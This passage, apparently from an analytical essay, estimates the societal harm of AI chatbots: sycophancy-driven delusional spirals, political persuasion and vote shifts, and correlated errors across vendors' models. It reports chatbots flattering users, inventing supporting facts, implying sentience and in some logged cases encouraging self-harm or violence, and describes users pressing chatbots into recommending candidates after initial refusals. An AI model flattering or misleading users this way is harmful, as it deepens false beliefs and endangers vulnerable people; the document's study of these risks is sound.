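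The share of the population diagnosed with psychosis can't serve as a background rate, because many people with a diagnosis have no symptoms in a given week or wouldn't mention them to a chatbot, while others have symptoms but no diagnosis. A fair comparison group would match ChatGPT's users in age, country and medical history, and would write a similar amount each week to someone or something else. Researchers would have to run the same detector on both groups' writing. They should also count new crises separately, because a person with a long illness can appear in the weekly figures repeatedly.

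The detector can produce many of the counted cases by mistake. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 300 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 270. If it also wrongly flags 0.043% of everybody else, it adds 430 false cases. The total would be 700 users, or 0.07% of the million, and more than 60% of them would be false alarms.

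Deaths are easier to count than delusions, but they have a background rate too. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, and cautions that this does not prove the conversations caused them. If 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, there would be about 90,000 suicides a year among 900 million users even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died. But a serious effect could also easily go unnoticed. A 1% increase would be 900 extra deaths a year, far more than the reported cases, and would be very hard to see in national statistics.

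OpenAI could get much closer to an answer than outsiders can by giving randomly chosen users a less flattering version of ChatGPT and counting the new crises in each group. The groups would need to be enormous, but ChatGPT has a very large number of users.

### How repeated agreement could produce certainty

A plausible mechanism would make it easier to believe that chatbots cause some of these crises. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes one. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows more and more confident in a false belief. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who always adjusts her confidence exactly as much as new evidence warrants, given her assumptions about its source. The researchers, mainly from MIT, examined whether flattery could mislead even her.

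In their example, a woman is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. She starts with even odds, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She gives an opinion, which varies with her confidence. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each headline has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
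3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. With probability π it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random.

A headline that suggests danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (60% against 40%), so each such reply multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. If she happens to voice a fear in the first round and the chatbot flatters her with such a headline, her confidence that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to voice the fear again, and a second supporting reply takes her to 69%. Once the replies supporting the fear outnumber those against it by 12, she is over 99% sure. The chatbot is not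 trying to persuade her, and would have made her just as certain that vaccines are safe if she had happened to voice that opinion first.

A simpler example shows how quickly this kind of error grows. Suppose that a chatbot agrees with everything, so its agreement contains no information, but the user treats each agreement as evidence of 2 to 1 in favour of his idea. Ten agreements turn even odds into

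2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

He is now 99.9% sure, when he should still be at 50%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of flattery, and counted how often the woman became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With no flattery, she almost never did. Flattery in only 10% of replies raised the rate significantly, and flattery in every reply raised it to 50%. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without regard to her opinion, misled her less often.

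They then tried two remedies. The first, a chatbot that could choose which fact to report but could not lie, reduced the spirals but did not stop them. When vaccines are safe, each headline has a 40% chance of suggesting danger, but at least one of the two does so 64% of the time. A truthful but flattering chatbot can therefore support her fear more often than the 60% she would expect if vaccines were dangerous. Batista and Griffiths found the same weakness in their number game.

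The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be flattering her. This informed user works out how much it flatters her as they talk. She was misled far less often than the naive user, but when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of replies, she was still misled more often than with an impartial one. Heavier flattery was easier for her to detect. A chatbot that flattered her truthfully misled her more often than one that invented facts, probably because its choices looked more natural.

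The study's title makes the danger to rational people sound greater than it is. The rates of up to 50% apply to a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. For someone who starts at even odds and understands her source correctly, Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to 1 in 99. The same limit applies to the informed user, averaged over the levels of flattery she thought possible. A warning that people fully understood could therefore prevent most spirals in this model. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in the rate of spirals could affect many people among a billion users.

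The model also leaves out most of what normally keeps people from becoming delusional. The woman hears from nobody except the chatbot, never forgets anything and spends up to 100 rounds on one question. She counts every reply as new evidence, but most people would give little extra weight to the tenth "you're right" from the same source. The man in the simpler example would stay at 2 to 1 if he treated all ten agreements as a single opinion.

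Even odds are also a strange starting point for a delusion. If he started with odds of a million to one against his being a prophet, ten agreements at 2 to 1 would still leave them at about 977 to one against. The researchers acknowledge that stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer, though flattery still increases them. Their simulations show how a serious suspicion could become certainty, but not why somebody would first take an outlandish idea seriously. The simulations also can't provide a rate for real users, because the researchers chose the starting odds and the strength of the evidence for illustration.

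### Chat logs from people in delusional spirals

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers defined 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to mark where each one appeared. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's marks agreed with human readers' marks 78% of the time.

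The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures should be read with some care, because they count summarising what the user has just said as a sign of sycophancy, and a good listener does that too.

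Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases, and the paper gives the share in which they encouraged it as 17% in one passage and 33% in others. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

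These logs can't establish how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues drew them from cases where something had already gone wrong. Some came from volunteers who believed that a chatbot had harmed them and others from a support group for such people, and several participants had already appeared in the press. The researchers also left out logs with no evidence of delusion. People who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm had no reason to volunteer, and neither did people who still believed their delusions.

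The lack of a comparison group also makes it hard to identify the cause. If chatbots flattered both these users and heavy users who stayed well in 80% of their messages, flattery alone would not explain why only some users were harmed, though it might still be necessary for the harm. Romantic talk may lengthen conversations, or people who chat for hours may be more likely to become attached. The researchers present these results as correlations and call for studies that can test causes.

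Although the logs are a selected sample, even one transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to harm himself proves that the model can fail in this way. A search through patients' records would give a better idea of frequency, because it doesn't depend on volunteers. Moore and colleagues mention one such review of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such reviews still miss people who never saw a psychiatrist.

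*DelusionEval* (2026) extracted 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users in delusional spirals and found that current chatbots, when given these histories, still responded with the behaviours typical of a spiral. Because the histories come from conversations that had gone badly wrong, the failure rate measures how a model handles a spiral once it is under way and provides little information about how often one starts.

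### A public-health problem, but not a catastrophe

Chatbot flattery quite likely causes widespread individual harm, the lowest of the three bars, given the documented cases, a plausible mechanism and the enormous number of conversations. The size of the harm is almost unknown. If one in 100 of the 48,000 daily conversations with signs of actual distortion led to serious harm for a new person, about 175,000 people a year would be seriously harmed. If one in 10,000 did, the total would be about 1,750. Existing studies are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth, but either would justify fixing the model.

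Chatbots also help people in crisis, so we should subtract the harm they prevent from the harm they cause. Suppose that each week ChatGPT makes things worse for 1,200 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning, and better for 12,000. Withdrawing it would do more harm than good. That wouldn't excuse the 1,200 cases if a model that flatters users less could avoid them and still help the 12,000.

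It is much harder to argue that these cases change how institutions or shared beliefs work. One man thinks he has discovered faster-than-light travel and another thinks he is a prophet, so their errors don't combine into a movement. Medical falsehoods are a possible exception. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude endorsed false claims about vaccines and HIV denial, and if enough people in one place adopted the same false belief about vaccines, a disease could return. But a flattering chatbot would also reassure people who trust vaccines, and the study did not measure the net effect on vaccination decisions.

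A few percent more suicides among ChatGPT's users would mean thousands of deaths, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's safety framework. That would be a terrible public-health failure. But these figures don't indicate a catastrophe, because hospitals, courts and governments would still function, and people could still change the product or stop using it.

The arithmetic gives every user equal weight, but a head of government in a delusional spiral could do far more damage than an ordinary user. Chandra and colleagues note that the powerful have always had flatterers, and that people often blame "yes-men" when leaders lose touch with reality. A chatbot could make this worse because it is available at all hours and, unlike a human adviser, can't lose its job for agreeing. But the danger would come from one person's power and weak checks on it, and it would be just as great if that person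 were the chatbot's only user.

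## Estimating a common push on political opinion and votes

Unlike delusions and bad personal advice, a political slant pushes people in the same direction, so small effects can add up to a shift in a country's average opinion. The size of that shift depends on how much a slanted conversation changes a voter's mind, how many voters have such conversations, and how much of the change lasts until they vote.

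Most of the large experiments on chatbots and politics tested models that researchers had told to persuade people. Their results set a rough ceiling, because a model that leans slightly by accident should sway people less in one conversation than a model that argues for one side as hard as it can.

### What a chatbot can do when it tries

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions raised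 it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, while one told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing.

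An accidental slant often consists of giving one side more facts, so these results offer a rough guide to its strength. Suppose a chatbot asked about rent control makes six claims against it and one in favour. If opposing claims cancel out, the remaining five would move the user by 1.5 points, at 0.30 points each. This is a rough guess, because the 0.30 is a correlation from conversations in which every claim supported the same side. But it suggests a push of a point or two, well below the 9.4 points of a determined advocate.

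Developers can also change the strength of a push without meaning to. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size, moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points.

Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had chatbots and people compete to change the views of British participants in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models moved participants by about 14 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for members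 of the public. The debaters reached 9.7 points after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

When the researchers made the models write short messages at human speed, the models lost their whole advantage over the coached debaters. They made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, which supports the view that volume of information matters most. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. If people miss outright errors, they are unlikely to notice that an answer has left something out.

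In a final experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. So chatbots can affect what people do as well as what they say. But only £1 was at stake, and people decided straight after the conversation.

### Candidates are harder to move than policies

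People may change their minds more readily about a housing policy than about a president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. Participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day, both before and after the conversation.

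Americans were 3.1 points more likely to choose Kamala Harris after talking to the pro-Harris model than after talking to the pro-Trump one. For Donald Trump, the corresponding difference was 2.2 points. These figures overstate the effect of a single slanted chatbot because they compare two pushes in opposite directions. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points during a pro-Harris conversation, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points during a pro-Trump one. These before-and-after changes lack a neutral comparison group, but they are closer to the effect of a single chatbot.

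The differences between opposing chatbots were much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States, probably because American voters had already made up their minds about Trump. They were 8.4 and 9.8 points for the two Canadian candidates and 9.5 and 6.3 for the two Polish ones. Information mattered here too, as Pierre Poilievre's gain in Canada over the conversation fell from 7.2 points to 2.5 when the model supporting him avoided facts and evidence.

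The chatbots might also have changed who voted. In the United States, each model raised the stated likelihood of voting among its candidate's existing supporters by 2.4 to 2.6 points, but the Canadian and Polish results were mixed.

Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real political settings. The warning may have put people on guard, so the experiment may understate the effect of a slant that nobody suspects. But it could also overstate the effect on votes, because people in a paid study are more attentive than most voters, and an intention stated minutes after a conversation is easier to change than a vote.

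### How much is left by election day

Political persuasion fades, and several of these studies contacted people again to see how fast. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For persuasion about candidates, a published summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

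The AI's effect held up less well in the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the team that had tested AI against debaters asked 2,782 participants for their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any increase in what they gave.

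A slanted conversation in January will therefore have little effect on a vote in November, but one the evening before could have nearly its full effect. People who ask a chatbot about their ballot probably tend to do so shortly before they vote, so late conversations matter most.

Repetition could make up for some of the fading. If views kept only 40% of the shift each month, ten months would leave 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. The actual figure of 14% suggests that fading slows down and a small part may stay. If every conversation permanently left 14% of its effect, seven conversations would leave about as much as one has at first. But this assumes that the seventh conversation moves the user as much as the first, which is unlikely if they have already heard the same facts. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

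### Getting voters into the conversation

A laboratory pays people to talk to a chatbot, but a political campaign has to find them and keep their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can only then accept it. The effect on a whole electorate is

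effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Experiments like those above measure only the second term, the effect on people who use the chatbot. If one voter in a hundred talks to a chatbot that moves its users by 10 points, the electorate moves by 0.1 points on average.

Chen and colleagues measured both steps. In their first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade Americans that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Each method raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. A second experiment compared the chatbot with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the chatbot did no better.

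The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside the laboratory. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, and 55 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot, at a cost of $3.68 per conversation including computing. If every 100 conversations produce five lasting supporters, each supporter costs

$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Paying people a dollar to take part brought this down to $53, and recruiting them through a survey website to $48. The comparable figure for video advertising was $100.

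That comparison is less favourable to chatbots than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 specialists how much of an advertisement's laboratory effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, in their calculation. With the median, winning a supporter by advertising would cost about $7. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way, although people who answer an advertisement may well be less attentive than paid participants.

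The recruitment figures are more informative than the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points on each of them, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.009 × 5, or about 0.04 points. The researchers estimated that reaching 130 million Americans this way would produce around 57,000 votes. They concluded that mass persuasion by chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods.

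This conclusion applies to campaigns that have to bring voters to a chatbot. A slant in ChatGPT or Gemini needs no advertising because users start the conversations themselves, though only those who ask about politics count as reached.

### Working out the size of the push

We can now put the parts together:

average shift = voters reached × share given slanted answers × shift × share that lasts

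"Voters reached" means the share of voters who discuss the election with a chatbot. The next term should count the answers that lean one way minus those that lean the other way. The shift is the average change in a person's chance of voting for the favoured candidate, compared with what they would have read or heard instead. The inputs below are illustrative.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
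| Voters reached | 10% | 30% |
| Share given slanted answers | 50% | 100% |
| Shift | 1 point | 4 points |
| Share that lasts | 50% | 50% |
| Average shift across all voters | 0.025 points | 0.6 points |

Among 150 million voters, the low case amounts to 37,500 votes and the high case to 900,000. If those votes would otherwise have gone to the opponent, the opponent also loses them, so the winning margin changes by twice as many votes. That is 0.05 percentage points in the low case and 1.2 in the high case.

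In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points, Arizona by 0.31 and Wisconsin by 0.63. The high case could have reversed all three results, but the low case could not have reversed any of them. Even the low case would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes decided the presidency, but so would many other things, including the design of the ballot paper. Neither case could have reversed Poland's 2025 presidential runoff, which had a margin of about 1.8 points.

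The high case is probably too high for an American presidential election. Its reach of 30% exceeds what current habits support. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. That is about 21% of adults, and some of them never ask about politics. The high case's shift of 4 points is about twice what Lin and colleagues measured when models openly campaigned for Harris. Chatbot answers are also unlikely to all lean the same way, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that models answered very differently when the user claimed to be a conservative.

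The estimate that 50% of the effect lasts could be too high or too low. If only 14% lasts, as in the ten-month follow-up, the two results fall to 0.007 and 0.17 points. If most of the conversations take place in the final week, the share that lasts should be well above half.

A more plausible guess might be that chatbots reach 15% of voters, half of those voters get answers that lean one way, the answers shift their votes by 1 point, and 80% of the shift lasts because the conversations happen late in the campaign. This would change vote share by 0.06 points and the margin by 0.12 points, which is half of Biden's lead in Georgia. But the people who ask a chatbot how to vote may be the least decided and so the easiest to move. If they shift by 2 points instead of 1, the margin changes by 0.24 points, which equals Biden's lead in Georgia. The evidence is too weak to choose between these estimates,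 and the difference could matter in a close election.

The shift also can't be converted directly into vote share, because most of the experiments measured agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 is less hostile to a policy but still opposes it, and may choose a candidate for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that AI's effects on attitudes could be uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

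### What chatbots told voters in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first since chatbots became a common source of political information. For *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, the American public radio network NPR interviewed several people who used chatbots to prepare. A graphic designer in West Virginia spent hours discussing his whole ballot with ChatGPT, which he described as a "people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever the user already favours. Others used chatbots to compare candidates for governor, or to learn about local races that their shrinking local newspapers no longer covered.

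A slant may matter most in local races. A voter who has heard of neither candidate for county commissioner has few beliefs to weigh against a one-sided answer and few other sources to correct it. This would fit the larger effects in Canada and Poland, although the candidates there were fairly well known. But a wrong result in a local race harms fewer people, and a model may have no consistent lean on candidates it has little information about.

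Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions from real voters. NPR reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had accessed the model partly through its API. The researchers replied that they had compared this with the ordinary website and found similar results.

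Such errors could stop people from voting, but they favour one party only if they affect another party's supporters more. Suppose a tenth of voters ask a chatbot how to vote, 5.9% of them get a misleading answer, and one in ten of those misses the election as a result. About 0.06% of voters would then lose their vote. This would be a real harm to each of them, but if they would have split 55 to 45 between the parties, the margin would change by only 0.006 percentage points.

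NPR also tried to get five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five chatbots declined at first. After two or three requests, including one from a user who claimed to be in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the stated preferences. An election adviser at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that chatbots should not recommend whom to vote for. But the lists are fairly reassuring about a common push, since the liberal and conservative personas both got candidates who suited them. Naming the most left-wing candidate to a user who asks for that may simply be a correct answer.

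The tests showed one way that chatbots with no political lean of their own could still push many users' opinions in the same direction. Campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat, and chatbots cited less trustworthy sources when users asked about attacks on a candidate. Chatbots could then spread the views of whoever published the most.

None of this measures whether the answers changed votes, and even a developer would find that difficult to measure. It could randomly give some users a more balanced version of its model before an election and check public records to see who voted. But the ballot is secret, so the developer would have to ask people which candidate they chose.

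### Why sceptics expect little effect

Researchers who doubt that AI will sway elections can point to a long history of similar alarms. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, and consider three ways AI might make misinformation worse.

Chatbots could produce more misinformation, but some researchers argue that the extra supply should make little difference because demand limits how much people consume. The internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads. Most people see very little of it, and the heaviest consumers are partisans and people with low trust in institutions who go looking for it.

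AI could also make misinformation more convincing, but forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets that seldom carry false stories. AI can improve reliable reporting too. Simon and colleagues calculate that, because reliable material is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh it.

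Finally, AI could tailor each message to its reader. They answer that targeted political advertising has had small and inconsistent effects, and that delivering a message costs more than writing it. Later evidence mostly supports them on tailoring. In the 2025 experiments, using information about the participant added less than half a point to the effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

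On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, in most cases with pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them through the recipients' friends. The effect on each person was tiny, but the total was large because the reminder reached so many people. The reminder favoured no party, however, so the extra votes need not have changed any result. It also affected turnout, which is easier to change than a voter's choice.

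The other precedent points more clearly towards small effects. Around the 2020 presidential election, researchers working with Meta changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months, for example by showing the newest posts first instead of using the usual ranking. Users' feeds changed considerably, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This is good evidence that rearranging a feed doesn't have large, quick effects, but weaker evidence about social media as a whole, because everyone in the study still lived in a country that had been using it for more than a decade.

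*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends this reasoning to language models. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce at scale, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. It makes an important exception for governments that control how AI is developed and could build their preferred account of events into it. That would be a common push on an entire population, though a deliberate one, with fewer rival sources to weaken it.

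The sceptics are right that attention is scarce and that most persuasion fades, but their general claim that people's political views are very hard to change now looks too strong, at least for the short term. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers on AI persuasion, told Scientific American that the results contradict it. Simon and colleagues also wrote mainly about false stories that somebody wants to spread. They set aside mistakes a chatbot makes when answering an ordinary user, because they saw no clear route from such mistakes to a serious risk for society.

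### The chatbot as an adviser

People ask for a chatbot's answer, unlike an advertisement, often when they have to make a decision, and they usually want help rather than an argument. Scarce attention is therefore much less of an obstacle, and users have less reason to be on guard unless they suspect a bias. If this reply to the sceptics is right, chatbots should change people's political views even when nobody has instructed the chatbots to do so.

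Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested this with 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Most participants discussed policy proposals with a model that acted as a discussion partner and was not told to persuade them. The rest discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On American political questions, people's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This average ignores direction, so it includes opposite changes that would cancel out and people's ordinary inconsistency between surveys. The common push was therefore smaller than 0.94 points. The researchers describe the shifts as modest compared with those produced by models told to persuade.

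Ordinary conversations do influence people, and Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls to judge whether that influence is bad. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups, and organisers ask for their opinions before and after. The changes are a reasonable guide to what people would think if they had time to consider a question properly, and people can accept the method without agreeing on the right answer.

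Across 65 proposals from earlier polls, the chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as deliberation had. The relationship was statistically significant for political questions and for questions about how chatbots should behave, but did not appear among people who had talked about travel. This is the best evidence that a chatbot's influence can be benign. For example, someone who changes her mind about nuclear power because she has learned how a modern reactor works has not been manipulated.

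Deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, but the chatbot conversations left the gap practically unchanged (0.03 points wider). The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the gap did not narrow, since a flattering partner challenges people less than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

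A good score on this benchmark does not rule out a slant. Suppose that deliberation changed support for three left-wing proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and that a chatbot changed it by −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. The chatbot's results are always half a point higher, so the correlation is perfect. But the chatbot raised average support for the left-wing proposals by half a point, while deliberation did not change it. To detect a common push, researchers would also have to code every proposal as left or right and compare the average shifts.

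The choice of topics also limits the result. About half of the proposals were about chatbots themselves, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. The study therefore provides little evidence on some of the issues where a slant would be most contentious.

Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower on most counts. But the six models had such similar effects on opinion that the researchers found no significant overall difference on any of the 12 topics after correcting for multiple comparisons. If the models share a slant, a voter who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may be pushed in the same direction by both.

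## Checking whether users and models make the same errors

A correlated error is one that many users or models make in the same direction, so it does not cancel out when people combine their judgments. If all users and models make the same mistake, a voter who doubts one chatbot's answer cannot catch the error by asking another, and citizens' mistakes do not balance out across a country.

### How a million people can be worth ten

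Suppose that many people guess the weight of an ox from a photograph. Each person's error has a personal part, such as a poor eye for size, and a shared part, because the camera angle makes the ox look heavier or lighter to everybody. Averaging the guesses shrinks the personal part and leaves the shared part untouched. If neither part favours high or low guesses over many such photographs, the variance of the average guess's error is

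s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

Here s² is the variance of one person's error (its average squared size), and N is the number of people. The correlation between two people's errors is r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when identical. In this example, r is also the fraction of s² that comes from the photograph.

When r is 0, only s²/N remains, so the average of a million people has a thousandth of one person's typical error. When r is 0.1, the variance is 0.1000009 × s². Ten independent people would do practically as well, since their variance is s²/10, and another billion people would make no visible difference. In general, N people are worth

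N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent ones.

Real crowds share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This weakens the earlier contrast between a model with a half-point lean and a million human advisers whose independent biases almost cancel. If the advisers' 5-point biases have a correlation of 0.1, their average is off by about 1.6 points (5 × √0.1), compared with half a point for the model.

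A chatbot can also make a crowd's average estimate less accurate while making each member's estimate more accurate. Suppose that people's errors and the chatbot's are all independent and typically 10 points, and that everyone moves 30% of the way towards the chatbot's answer. Each person's typical error falls from 10 points to √(7² + 3²), or 7.6. But the typical error of a million people's average rises from 0.01 points to 3, because every estimate now includes 30% of the chatbot's error, which averaging doesn't remove. People have good reason to keep asking the chatbot because their own estimates improve, and they can't see the crowd's loss in their own results.

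### Do three companies' models count as three opinions?

A choice of vendors would restore variety if their models made different errors. Spiro's study, a single-author preprint, tested this with 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes". Spiro calculated each model's error as

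error = p − o

where p is the model's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. The models may have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average was then 0.78. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

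By the formula above, three models with this correlation are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. (Spiro gives about 1.3.) Somebody who consulted all three would gain little more than somebody who consulted one.

The figure of 0.77 is harder to interpret than it looks, because every model's error subtracts the same outcome. Suppose that two models produce random probabilities, unrelated to each other or to events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each model adds 0.04 of its own, so the correlation between their errors is

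0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

Two random number generators would appear more alike than the models in the study. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1.

The 0.77 is still meaningful. If every model gives a low probability to an event that then happens, averaging their forecasts cannot remove the error, so 1.2 fairly describes how little the average gains. But neither figure shows that the models share a bias. The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 also comes from earlier research, and a fair comparison would apply the same calculation to individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

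A rough correction is possible with the published scores. The Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084 on these questions. Suppose that all of this was surprise that no forecaster could have avoided. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163, of which 77%, or 0.125, was shared. Without the surprise, the correlation would be

(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.163 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5

and the three models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. This could be off in either direction. The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, so more of the outcome may have been unforeseeable for the models, but the crowd also probably made some avoidable errors. Either way, three vendors provide much less than three opinions.

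### Some variety is left

Researchers can avoid the problem of the shared outcome by comparing predictions directly. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, did this for five models on 113 forecasting questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made predictions very similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those of Grok 4 and a model the researchers specially trained differed more. The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best combination's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant guesses of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because another model could take its place.

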